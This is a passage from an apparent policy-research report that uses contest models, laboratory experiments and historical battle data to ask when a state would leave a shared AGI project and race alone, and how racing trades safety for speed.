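p / (1 − p) = e^(m(X − Y))

where X and Y are the performance of the stronger and the weaker state, and m is the decisiveness of the race, which plays the same part as r in the Tullock contest.

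The two forms can give very different chances of winning for the same lead. Suppose a state leads by 20 to 10, then both sides add 90, making it 110 to 100. Under the ratio form with r = 1, the state's chance of winning falls from 67% to 52%. Under the difference form, with m chosen so that a gap of 10 gives a 67% chance, it stays at 67%. If winning is worth 100 and losing 10, the state can expect 57 from the race under the ratio form and 70 under the difference form, before subtracting the cost of racing. A half share of a joint project worth 120 is 60, so the choice of form could decide whether the state leaves.

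If both sides instead multiply their performance by ten, to 200 and 100, the ratio form leaves the chance at 67% and the difference form raises it to 99.9%.

Whether the difference form or the Tullock form is right depends on how one measures performance. If each doubling of effective effort adds the same amount to performance, then performance is the logarithm of effective effort. Since e^(m·ln(kx)) equals (kx)^m, the difference form then becomes a Tullock contest with r = m. If the lead is measured in months, the difference form implies that a year's lead gives the same odds in a two-year race as in a ten-year one. That seems reasonable for a short race but doubtful for a long one.

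### Racing by cutting precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each competitor has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a competitor down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the competitor with the highest performance always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

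Emery-Xu and colleagues reproduce this model as the most decisive case of their own. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the states, so η is the prize spread. With a capability lead of 1, the stronger state could take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. If both states know the lead and it is smaller than η, the stronger state's safety level is the lead divided by η.

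With η = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the stronger state chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. The weaker state could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.1, but its AI would then work just under 10% of the time, so winning would be worth slightly less than losing. Losing is worth 0.1 to it, because a safe loss is worth 0.2 and happens half the time. If the stronger state chose a higher safety level, the weaker one would gain by overtaking it.

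Suppose the two states have equal shares in a joint project that faces no rival and takes every precaution. The project is worth 1.2, the payoff from a safe win plus the payoff from a safe loss, so each share is worth 0.6. With a lead of 0.4, the stronger state expects 0.5 from a race and should stay. It should leave once its lead passes 0.48, even though the race would then have a 40% chance of ending in disaster. Leaving at that point would reduce its partner's payoff from 0.6 to 0.12.

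Emery-Xu and colleagues use the difference form instead of assuming that the better performer always wins. They prove that when states don't know their rivals' capabilities, risk rises with decisiveness except where the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than a near coin toss, although in their simulations risk rises sharply over most of the range of decisiveness. The next table, calculated from their formula, shows what this means for leaving an equal split when η = 0.8 and both states know the lead.

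| Decisiveness (m) | Leaves if its lead is above | Its chance of winning at that lead | Chance of disaster at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 57% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 72% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 85% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 92% | 39% |
| Without limit | 0.48 | 100% | 40% |

At low decisiveness, cutting precautions hardly improves a state's odds of winning, so two equal states take every precaution. Racing then adds no danger, and any lead makes a solo program better than an equal share. As decisiveness (m) rises from 2.5 to about 10, the danger grows faster than the favourite's odds improve, so a state needs a bigger lead to justify leaving. Above about 10, the danger levels off and the favourite is nearly certain to win, which makes leaving more attractive again. In the Tullock contest, where states race by spending, the threshold for leaving an equal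 split only fell as decisiveness rose. If states in an AGI race sacrifice safety more than money, moderate decisiveness would do more to keep them in an equal project.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness increases as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and it was unclear how much of an advantage more money would buy. By 1942 the estimates were good enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. If AGI followed the same course, a strong member would have the most reason to leave early, when it could run its own program without taking many risks.

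An exit could also change what the states know about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which both states know each other's capability with one in which each knows only its own. In their main example, with η = 0.9, the race is safer with public knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. Members of a joint project presumably know each other's capabilities well, so a race that began with an exit would start with public knowledge.

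That knowledge would go out of date. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A former partner that feared it was behind might similarly rush and cut precautions, which would lower the value of the solo program it was racing against.

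Both programs might also run dangerous tests, whichever wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster, the risk increases, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The thresholds in the table count only the winner's precautions, so they are probably too low.

### Racing or holding back

Other models reduce the choice to two options. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two equal countries that each choose between a baseline program and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance is less than half. If either accelerates,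 both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

If A = 100, B = 10 and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning, accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by a quarter of the prize spread, or 22.5. When c is below 22.5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. When c is above 22.5, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, so they face a coordination problem.

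With c = 20, each country expects 55 if both hold back. A country that accelerates alone gets 57.5 and leaves the other with 12.5. If both accelerate, each gets 35.

Abraham and colleagues do not consider a joint project, but their payoffs suggest that a prisoner's dilemma would not break one up. Suppose two countries own equal shares, worth 55 each, in a careful project, and that leaving means starting an accelerated program. The leaver would get 57.5 only if its former partner continued at the baseline speed. In this model the best reply to acceleration is always to accelerate, because the cost c falls on both countries anyway. The leaver should therefore expect 35, and it would leave only if its share of the project were below 32%. The temptation exists in the original game because both countries choose at the same moment, whereas a state that withdraws from a treaty gives its partner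 time to respond.

The RAND report also has a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries receive interim returns until it does. With the numbers above, accelerating alone is worth 2.5 more than holding back once AGI arrives, so the baseline program has to yield higher returns in the meantime to offset this. If each country sticks to one speed throughout, the baseline must yield at least 0.63 more per round than accelerating alone when AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round. The required difference rises to 2.5 when the chance is 50%, and to 10 when it is 80%.

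A joint project that pays its members well from the start, for example from sales of access to its early models, should be harder to leave. This incentive to stay weakens as AGI comes closer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, examine the choice between racing and pausing when one state is ahead. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. The stronger state wins with probability

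p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

if both race or both pause, where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. This is the difference form with m = 1/σ. Pausing means halting temporarily to take every precaution, and it removes the risk of catastrophe completely. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's odds, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the prize spread, which is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues allow C to be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can do more harm than a safe win does good.

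Suppose the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1 and the stronger state's lead gives it a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice. A careful joint project is worth 1, so an equal share is worth 0.5. The next table applies the payoffs and thresholds from the preprint's appendix to the decision to leave.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Stable outcome after an exit | Stronger state's payoff from leaving | Decision with a half share |
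|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | 0.55 | Leave |
| 1 | Both race | 0.47 | Stay |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | 0.17 or 0.73 | Depends on which it expects |
| 5 | Both pause | 0.73 | Leave |

A greater fear of catastrophe (a higher C) can lead a state to stay or to leave. Up to a point, it makes the race after an exit less attractive, so the state stays. But when C is high enough, both states would be careful even as rivals, so the stronger one could leave without starting a dangerous race and would keep its 73% chance of winning everything.

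This result assumes that two cautious national programs are as safe as one joint program. If separate programs were more dangerous no matter how cautious they were, a very high C would again be a reason to stay.

When one state has a large lead, the two may behave differently from each other after an exit. If the stronger state has a 95% chance of winning at equal caution and C is 1, it pauses while the weaker one races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The stronger state's payoff is about 0.79, so it should leave the joint project and give up an equal share, even though its rival will race recklessly.

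### How fast and how far states would race

A state with only two options cannot choose to race a little more slowly. In Gan's model of three AI labs, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab's odds of beating a rival depend on how many months earlier it finishes. Each month of lead multiplies those odds by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

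The racing labs spend half their computing on research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If the contest were half as decisive, the race would take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as decisive, the race would take 15 months, with an 81% chance.

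Gan breaks down a lab's reasons for hurrying by asking how much another month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, before the lab accepts it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, and 0.075 of this comes from the contest for the prize. A lab that pledged to slow down on its own would therefore gain by speeding up again.

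With a stake of 1 for every lab and a prize of 3 for the winner, an equal division with no risk or delay would give each lab 2. Under the common rule, the 6% risk and 69 months of discounting at 3% a year reduce the value of that share to 1.59. If one lab left and all three raced at full speed, even a lab certain to win would expect only 0.96, so a lab should stay however strong it is.

The result changes if the other two stay together, because Gan's model predicts a slower and safer race between two competitors, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. The leaver then needs about an 87% chance of winning for leaving to be better than keeping its share, assuming its lead doesn't change the overall risk. At Gan's level of decisiveness, this requires a lead of more than two years.

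These calculations depend heavily on the assumed 75%, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports results for a full-speed risk of 25%. A lab would then need at most a 60% chance of winning to justify leaving, even if all three raced. Gan also assumed the decisiveness, choosing the value at which racing labs would put half their computing into research.

Members of a joint project might struggle to build a large lead over each other. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Pooling research in a joint project would have some of the same effect, since a member who left would know roughly as much as its partners. Any lead would then have to come from chips, researchers or secret work.

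In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far competitors would go before stopping. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop for good at any time. A disaster would end all profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading technology advances. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

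In one of their examples, a firm's profit is its share of a prize that grows with its own technology. The difference form determines the shares, with a sensitivity of γ. The loser has no fixed payoff L, and simply receives a smaller share. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which the risk of disaster per unit of time equals

β + γ/2

where β is the growth rate of the prize. The γ/2 is what a firm gains from taking market share when the two are level. With β = 0.3, and a risk that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the limit is about 1.0 units of time when γ = 0 and about 3.5 when γ = 1. Greater sensitivity makes the firms carry the technology much further.

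This implies that leaving a joint project becomes less attractive as the technology becomes more dangerous. Before the limit, a state that left could gain by pressing ahead, but beyond it the state would want to stop as soon as its former partner did, so it would have little use for a solo program.

But each state has to see that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that when news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Members of a joint project can watch each other's work from the inside. A state that left would lose that access and might start a race that neither side knew how to end.

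*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A project with many members could therefore break up into a race that each would rather not win at that level of safety. If members expect this, the prospect of a complete break-up should deter them more strongly from leaving than it does in the Tullock contest, where a solo program is never worth less than L.

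### Is racing a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham and colleagues present a model with two outcomes, one of which is a prisoner's dilemma, and expect governments to keep accelerating until they find ways to coordinate. Roussel and colleagues cite Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, who describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were sure that the other would too.

In Roussel and colleagues' own model, the prisoner's dilemma is only part of the region in which both states race. With C = 1 in the table above, the weaker state races whatever the stronger one does, but the stronger one races only because it expects the weaker one to. That case is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the stronger state would pause if the weaker one did.

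Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm keeps going whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profits, but prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops when the risk is high. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in January 2026 answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that all his rivals joined. In a prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested answer would be no. But a company head's public statement is weak evidence of what a government would do in secret.

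The disagreement is mainly about parameter values. For two equal states in a winner-take-all race with σ = 0.1, Roussel and colleagues' formula makes a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers this threshold to 0.76, while reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 instead lowers it to 0.81. The race will look like a trust dilemma to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe could mean human extinction, but like a prisoner's dilemma to someone who thinks losing would be almost as bad as a catastrophe.

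Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing opinion polls, open letters and the founding of national AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how a government would weigh a 15% risk of catastrophe against defeat by a rival.

A joint project may be more stable if its members would face a prisoner's dilemma after an exit. Leaving would then be certain to set off a race, so a member would compare its share with the low payoff from that race. If both states might hold back after an exit, a strong member can hope to leave and still avoid the danger, as at C = 3 in the table.

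### Breaking an agreement in secret

A member that secretly breaks the agreement may avoid the quick response that penalizes an open exit, and it can keep drawing its share while it prepares its own program. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) analyses secret advances during a pause agreed by two countries. The model has no shares to divide, but it shows how the temptation to defect can grow over time.

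Two countries stop making their AI more capable when one is six months behind the other. Both keep building data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months. A country that secretly resumed research would therefore close the same gap faster the later it started. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still paused, if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later.

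The other country has to discover the breach and respond within that time. As the time available shrinks, deterring a breach requires more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, monitoring reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the time available has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while at double the cost the pause cannot hold even at the start. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

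Gan compares this with Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause is almost twice as long as the one in the example, even when monitoring is cheap. The example's payoffs are assumed, so the direction of change is more informative than the dates.

The members of a joint project could have even less time if they had similar amounts of computing at home. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Because 4.4 months is already below the limit of 6.9 months, the pause would presumably fail at once on the same figures.

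A member that left openly would lose access to its partners' research. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. A state that depended this much on its partners would advance far more slowly once they shut it out. A state with a secret program would continue to benefit from its partners' research until they discovered the program.

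The shrinking response time matters most if the joint project pauses to make its AI safer. A member working alone usually has to catch up with a project that keeps advancing, but during a pause the project's AI stops advancing while the member's own computing power keeps growing. If members keep their own data centres, a fixed share would therefore be least likely to keep them in the project during a safety pause.

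## Laboratory experiments on contests and on dividing a prize

The formulas for solo payoffs assume that each state spends the equilibrium amount. Economists have tested this assumption since the late 1980s by having volunteers, mostly university students, compete for small cash prizes. The volunteers usually spend much more than the formulas predict, which makes a contest worth less to them. That would favor staying in a joint project. But the same volunteers often turn down good offers in order to compete, so people may leave a joint project even when they would do better by staying.

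### How much people overspend

In a typical experiment, researchers give participants some money and match them anonymously in pairs or small groups. Each participant decides how much to spend on winning a prize, and a computer then draws a winner by the raffle rule (r = 1). Participants usually play many rounds, often against new opponents. Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989, with pairs competing for $8. In equilibrium each player spends $2, and the participants spent $2.24 on average.

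Their 12% excess is low compared with other experiments. Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) compares 30 studies of contests between equally strong players, 28 of which found significant overspending. Median spending was 72% above the prediction, and the 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256% above it. In several of them the average player lost money. The median was lower, at about 50%, among the 18 results for two-player contests.

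Overspending gets worse as the number of contestants rises. Lim, Matros and Turocy found overspending of 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. If a joint project with nine equal members broke up completely and each state raced alone, each would in theory net 1.2% of the prize spread. If they overspent as much as the nine players did, each would instead lose about 21% of the spread. A break-up would then be a far stronger deterrent than in theory, at least for a member that expected the overspending.

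Participants who should spend the same amount also differ a great deal. Sheremeta reports that more risk-averse and more loss-averse participants spend less, and that some participants spend more after winning the previous round, as if they believed they were on a lucky streak. A government that knew its rival's capability exactly could therefore still predict the rival's spending badly.

### What overspending does to a solo program

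In the earlier example (W = 100, L = 10, G = 10) with k = 2 and r = 1, both sides spend 20 in equilibrium. If both overspend by the same percentage, their odds stay the same and they lose more money. The table shows the result for several rates of overspending. Sheremeta's statistical comparison of the studies predicts the 22% rate for two contestants who meet new opponents each round and start with as much money as the prize is worth.

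| Both overspend by | Each spends | Solo payoff, stronger state | Solo payoff, weaker state | Smallest share that keeps the stronger state in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 50 | 20 | 42% |
| 22% | 24.4 | 45.6 | 15.6 | 38% |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 10 | 33% |
| 72% | 34.4 | 35.6 | 5.6 | 30% |

At the typical rate of overspending for two players, 50%, the stronger state's solo payoff falls from 50 to 40, and the weaker state gets no more than if it had conceded. When L and the cooperation gain are zero, the capability ratio at which a state should leave an equal split rises from 2.41 to 3.30, or to 3.71 if the rate is 72%.

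Most of this loss comes from the rival's spending. If the stronger state kept to 20 while its rival spent 30, it would get only 41.4. If it alone spent 30, it would get 47.5. Limiting its own spending therefore wouldn't protect a government from most of the loss if its former partner spent more.

In an all-pay contest, the stronger state can guarantee victory by spending 45 only if its rival never spends more than 90. A rival that overspends would break this guarantee. In a well-known classroom game devised by Martin Shubik, players bid for a dollar, and both the winner and the runner-up must pay. They often end up paying more than a dollar. If the rival might spend 120, the stronger state must spend 60 to be certain of winning, and its guaranteed payoff drops from 55 to 40.

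### Mistakes or a taste for winning

These calculations include only the prize and the money spent. Whether they describe what a state would want to do depends on why people overspend.

One explanation is that people make mistakes. Small mistakes in a contest lose little. A state that overspends by half loses only 2.5, as the 47.5 above illustrates. Players also see only a win or a loss, so they can't easily tell whether a different amount would have been better. Sheremeta tested this explanation by changing how much players had available to spend. Four players competed for a prize of 120, for which the predicted spending is 22.5 each. They spent 29.3 on average with 60 available and 21.0 with 40 available. This fits the explanation, because if people choose partly at random, a higher ceiling lets them make larger mistakes. Sheremeta warns that players with 60 are also richer, which may make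 them more willing to spend.

In a later analysis of the same 30 studies, reported by Chowdhury and Marini (2024) in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, overspending first rose and then fell as contestants got more money relative to the prize. At the low end, the two studies in Sheremeta's survey with no significant overspending both kept players from spending anywhere near the value of the prize. A chip shortage could similarly limit spending in an AGI race and bring the solo payoff closer to the value the formula gives.

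Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. At the end of an experiment with four-player groups, Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, and more than 40% of the participants still paid to try to win it. Those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real one. Some of them may have bid only because they thought the experimenter expected it, or because they had misunderstood the game, so the share who bid because they enjoy winning is probably smaller. Other studies find that people will spend money to end up ahead of their opponents, even if this leaves them with less.

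The two explanations have opposite implications for leaving. Suppose winning is worth an extra 45 to each state, in pride or status, on top of the 90. Both states then spend 30, the same as if they overspent by half through mistakes. But the stronger state now values its solo program at 10 + (2/3 × 135) − 30 = 70, compared with 40 if the overspending were a mistake. A half share of the joint project is worth 60, so the stronger state should stay if it overspends by mistake but would leave if it cares about winning for its own sake. This assumes that sharing in a joint success brings none of the same satisfaction, which is plausible for a government that wants its country to be first.

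Sheremeta doesn't say how much of the excess spending comes from each cause, and calls it an open question whether some of the causes are related. Misjudged odds are an unlikely cause in a race between two states. The usual theory of how people distort probabilities predicts that two equal contestants will spend only about half the equilibrium amount, because both underrate their even chance of winning.

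### One winner or a divided prize

An AGI race might not have a single winner. The leader could instead take the larger part of a market or gain more influence. At r = 1, risk-neutral contestants value a two-thirds chance of a prize the same as two thirds of it, so dividing the prize instead of awarding it all to one winner shouldn't affect their spending.

In these experiments, players overspent less when they divided the prize than when one player won all of it. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy in which groups of four competed for a prize of 80. When one player won everything, players spent 26.2 on average, against a prediction of 15. When they divided the prize in proportion to their efforts, they spent amounts closer to the prediction, differed less from each other and moved towards the equilibrium over time. The improvement was greater when the cost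 of effort rose more steeply, because large mistakes became more expensive. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton also found less overspending with a divided prize.

Dividing the prize gives contestants clearer feedback and removes the pleasure of being the only winner, so the result fits both explanations. For a state considering a solo program, this means the formulas are probably more reliable if the losing side would keep a substantial part of the market. If the winner would dominate completely, the race is likely to cost more than the formulas predict.

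Experiments that vary decisiveness point to another gap between theory and behavior. In theory, two equal contestants each spend a quarter of the prize at r = 1 and half of it in an all-pay contest, where the larger effort wins for certain. Potters, de Vries and van Winden tested both contests with pairs of players in 1998. In the r = 1 contest, a raffle, players spent an average of 5.05 for a prize of 12, or 42% of it, which is nearly the share predicted for the all-pay contest. According to Sheremeta, overspending is also common in all-pay experiments, but it doesn't always appear with only two contestants, and it didn't in the 1998 study.

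If that pattern held between unequal states, decisiveness would matter more to the decision to leave. In theory, a state with k = 2 gets 50 at r = 1 and 55 in an all-pay contest. With 50% overspending at r = 1 and none in the all-pay contest, it would get 40 and 55. The evidence for this is thin because it combines results for equal players with a formula for unequal ones.

### Unequal players and a fair coin

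Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, came closest to testing the choice between an equal share and a contest. Two players could make a binding agreement to toss a fair coin for a prize of 100. If either refused, they fought a contest with r = 1. The 180 participants were students at an American university, and each took part in one of four treatments, with or without the coin and with a capability ratio of 1.5 or 4.

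The coin toss is worth 50 to each player, the same as an equal share of a project with no cooperation gain, so the threshold derived earlier, k = 2.41, applies here too. The stronger player can expect 36 from fighting at k = 1.5 and should accept the coin toss, but can expect 64 at k = 4 and should refuse it.

The players only partly followed this prediction. When they were nearly equal, the coin prevented some contests but not all. It also prevented some contests between very unequal players, where in theory the stronger one should always fight. The weaker players almost always chose the coin, so whether there was a contest depended mainly on the stronger ones.

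Some strong players thus accepted half when they should have expected 64 from fighting. Overspending doesn't fully explain this. With k = 4 each side should spend 16, and spending would have to reach 30, or 88% above the prediction, before fighting was worth no more than the coin toss. With the usual overspending of 50%, fighting would still be worth 56. Risk aversion doesn't explain it either, because an 80% chance of winning is less of a gamble than a coin toss. That leaves a preference for fairness or a poor grasp of the odds. A strong state might also hesitate to leave an equal arrangement, particularly one with close allies, but its government answers to voters who may see half as a bad deal rather than a fair one.

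### Offers before a contest

In Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, the share is an offer from the other player. In each of 30 rounds, the 104 undergraduate participants were paired with a new, equally strong opponent and competed for a prize of 60 at r = 1. In some sessions, one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out of the contest. If the offer was binding and the other player accepted, there was no contest and the player who made the offer took the prize. If it was non-binding, the other player could take the payment and still compete.

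Each player can expect to net 15 from an equilibrium contest, so a binding offer of about 15 should always succeed. A non-binding offer is pointless in theory, because it doesn't prevent the contest.

| | No offers | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Contests avoided | 0% | 68% | 14% |
| Average spending per player in a contest | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
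| What a pair earned together | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |
| What a pair should have earned in theory | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Without offers, the pairs wasted nearly the whole prize. Binding agreements saved most of it, but players rejected about a third of the offers. The rejected offers averaged 23.3, or 39% of the prize, while players who went on to fight gained 3.5 on average. Players accepted 17% of offers up to 20, 69% of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40.

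These rejections are the best laboratory evidence that people will leave even when leaving costs them money. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that a taste for winning may be part of the reason. They also see a resemblance to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse small offers in that game. In earlier experiments with it, proposers who had earned their position offered less and had their offers rejected less often. Members of a joint AGI project might likewise tolerate unequal shares more easily if the shares reflected visible contributions.

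The result matters most when a member's share is close to the minimum it should accept. At k = 3 and r = 1, a weaker state should in theory stay for anything above 6.25% of the project. Equally strong players in this experiment often refused offers well above their theoretical minimum of 25%, so a treaty that gave a weak member only slightly more than it could win by racing would probably fail, although a member that knew it was weak might accept less.

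The non-binding offers resemble a treaty that nobody can enforce. Most players still offered something, and in 14% of cases the contest didn't take place, but most of the improvement came from milder contests. When a player accepted a positive offer and fought anyway, the two spent about 24 each on average, compared with nearly 28 when the player rejected it. Kimbrough and Sheremeta think offers may signal a willingness to cooperate. If so, states that had once tried to share AGI might race each other less fiercely than states that had never tried. But a state that felt betrayed by a partner's exit might race harder, and the experiment can't test this, because the players were anonymous strangers who changed partners every round.

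The players also had almost no other way to communicate. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang in which two contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend close to nothing. Former partners in a joint project would have diplomatic channels, so the anonymous experiments may overstate how much they would spend on a race. But they would also have more reason to suspect each other of cheating.

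### Joining an alliance or fighting alone

In Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, three players competed for a prize of 450. Two of them could first choose whether to ally against the third. If they disagreed, chance decided. Each ally chose their own effort. In the comparison treatment, a computer decided whether the two would be allies. Each participant played 15 rounds with changing partners.

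In theory, the two players earn the same whether or not they ally. Yet they often allied, in some cases even when they had to pay to do so. Alliances that players chose put in significantly more effort than those the computer imposed. In *Brothers in Arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath found mild free-riding in imposed alliances, so members who joined a project voluntarily, and chose to stay after another member left, might be an even stronger opponent.

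Players committed to spending more than average preferred to stand alone. When the computer forced them into an alliance, they spent even more and their partners spent less, so they had good reason to avoid it. The published version, by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), adds that players with little motivation to compete tended to join alliances and free-ride on others.

"Strong" in this experiment refers to motivation rather than the capability ratio. A state could be eager to win without having better researchers or chips. The finding suggests that the first member to leave a joint project would be unusually willing to spend, so its partners would face a more expensive race than they would against an average member. A fixed share also encourages this kind of exit if it gives a state that contributes little as much as one that contributes a lot. Forethought's proposal limits the problem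 by making members invest in proportion to their equity, but a member could still hold back contributions other than money.

### Students and governments

The sums at stake in these experiments are small. Kimbrough and Sheremeta's participants earned an average of $22.00 for a 90-minute session, including a $20 fee for showing up, and the lowest total was $15.75. A student who overspends by half loses a few dollars, but a government that did the same would waste billions and have to explain it. Larger potential losses should encourage more careful calculation, but they might also make a government so afraid of defeat that it spent more.

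Some differences between students and governments suggest that governments would overspend less. Sheremeta reports that pairs of people deciding together spent 25% less than individuals, and governments decide in groups. People also spend less when they have earned the money rather than been given it. But governments might overspend more because they would have no practice races before the real one, and overspending falls, though it doesn't disappear, as players gain experience. The range of 22% to 72% in the table of solo payoffs is therefore only a guide.

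The findings about direction are more useful than the rates. Participants overspend even in contests with simple rules, known prizes and known odds. Governments would have only rough estimates of all of these, so there is little reason to expect them to hit the equilibrium exactly. The rejected offers are harder to apply to governments. A student can angrily refuse an offer of 23 out of 60 and forget about it, while a cabinet would have advisers who could point out that the fight was worth 3.5. Experiments with students can't show how often such advice would prevail over national pride.

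## Measurements of decisiveness and of the prize, from past contests and AI data

In laboratory contests, the experimenter sets the decisiveness, r. A government considering leaving a joint AGI project would have to estimate r, as well as the prize spread, D, which is how much better winning would be than losing. Records of past battles allow rough estimates of r. No AGI race has finished, so the AI data show only who is ahead and by how much. D is even harder to estimate, because nobody has yet seen what AGI would let one state do to another.

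### Estimating r from wins and losses

Taking logarithms of the Tullock formula gives

r = ln(odds of winning) / ln(ratio of effective efforts)

If sides with twice their rival's effective effort win two times in three, r is ln 2 / ln 2 = 1. If they win four times in five, r is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

Usually only spending is visible, not effective effort. The capability ratio, k, then enters as a second unknown:

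ln(odds) = r·ln(k) + r·ln(x/y)

If a state wins two thirds of its contests when both sides spend the same, the result fits both k = 2 with r = 1 and k = 4 with r = 0.5. Telling these apart requires contests with different ratios of spending. If the same state wins four fifths of its contests when it spends twice as much as its rival, doubling its spending has doubled its odds of winning from 2:1 to 4:1, so r is 1 and k is 2. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for win-or-loss outcomes, estimates r from many contests at once as the slope of the best-fitting line.

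Estimating r reliably takes many contests. If the stronger side has twice the effective effort in each of 100 contests and wins 67 of them, the estimate of r is about 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on either side would take about 900 contests. Contests between nearly equal sides are much less informative. If the stronger side had only 10% more effort, 100 contests would give an interval of about 4 on either side.

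### What battles show

Decisiveness can be estimated from battles because historians have recorded the size of the armies and who won. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang 2011) uses battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. The first version of these estimates, from 2009, used the ratio form for both sets. The ranges and the last column are calculated from the estimates and their standard errors.

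| Battles | Number | Measure of effort | Estimated r | 95% range | Chance of winning with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth-century Europe | 315 | Number of soldiers | 0.70 | 0.47 to 0.94 | 62% |
| Second World War | 188 | Ratio of combat power | 3.42 | 2.1 to 4.7 | 91% |

The two estimates are on opposite sides of r = 2, the point above which the payoffs are those of an all-pay contest. Military technology may have made battles more decisive in the three centuries between the two sets of battles. But the two sets also measure effort differently. A count of soldiers leaves out guns, training and supplies, and errors in measuring effort lower the estimate of r. If half of the variation in recorded strength were noise, the estimate would be about half the true value.

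The figures for the Second World War could err in the other direction, making strength look more decisive than it was. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes the main collection of battle data, in which military historians rated each army's morale, leadership and other qualities. The historians knew who had won, so they may have rated the winners too highly. The paper cites a study by Reiter and Stam, which argues that this bias is mild because a strong bias would have produced strong correlations between the ratings and the results, and few appeared.

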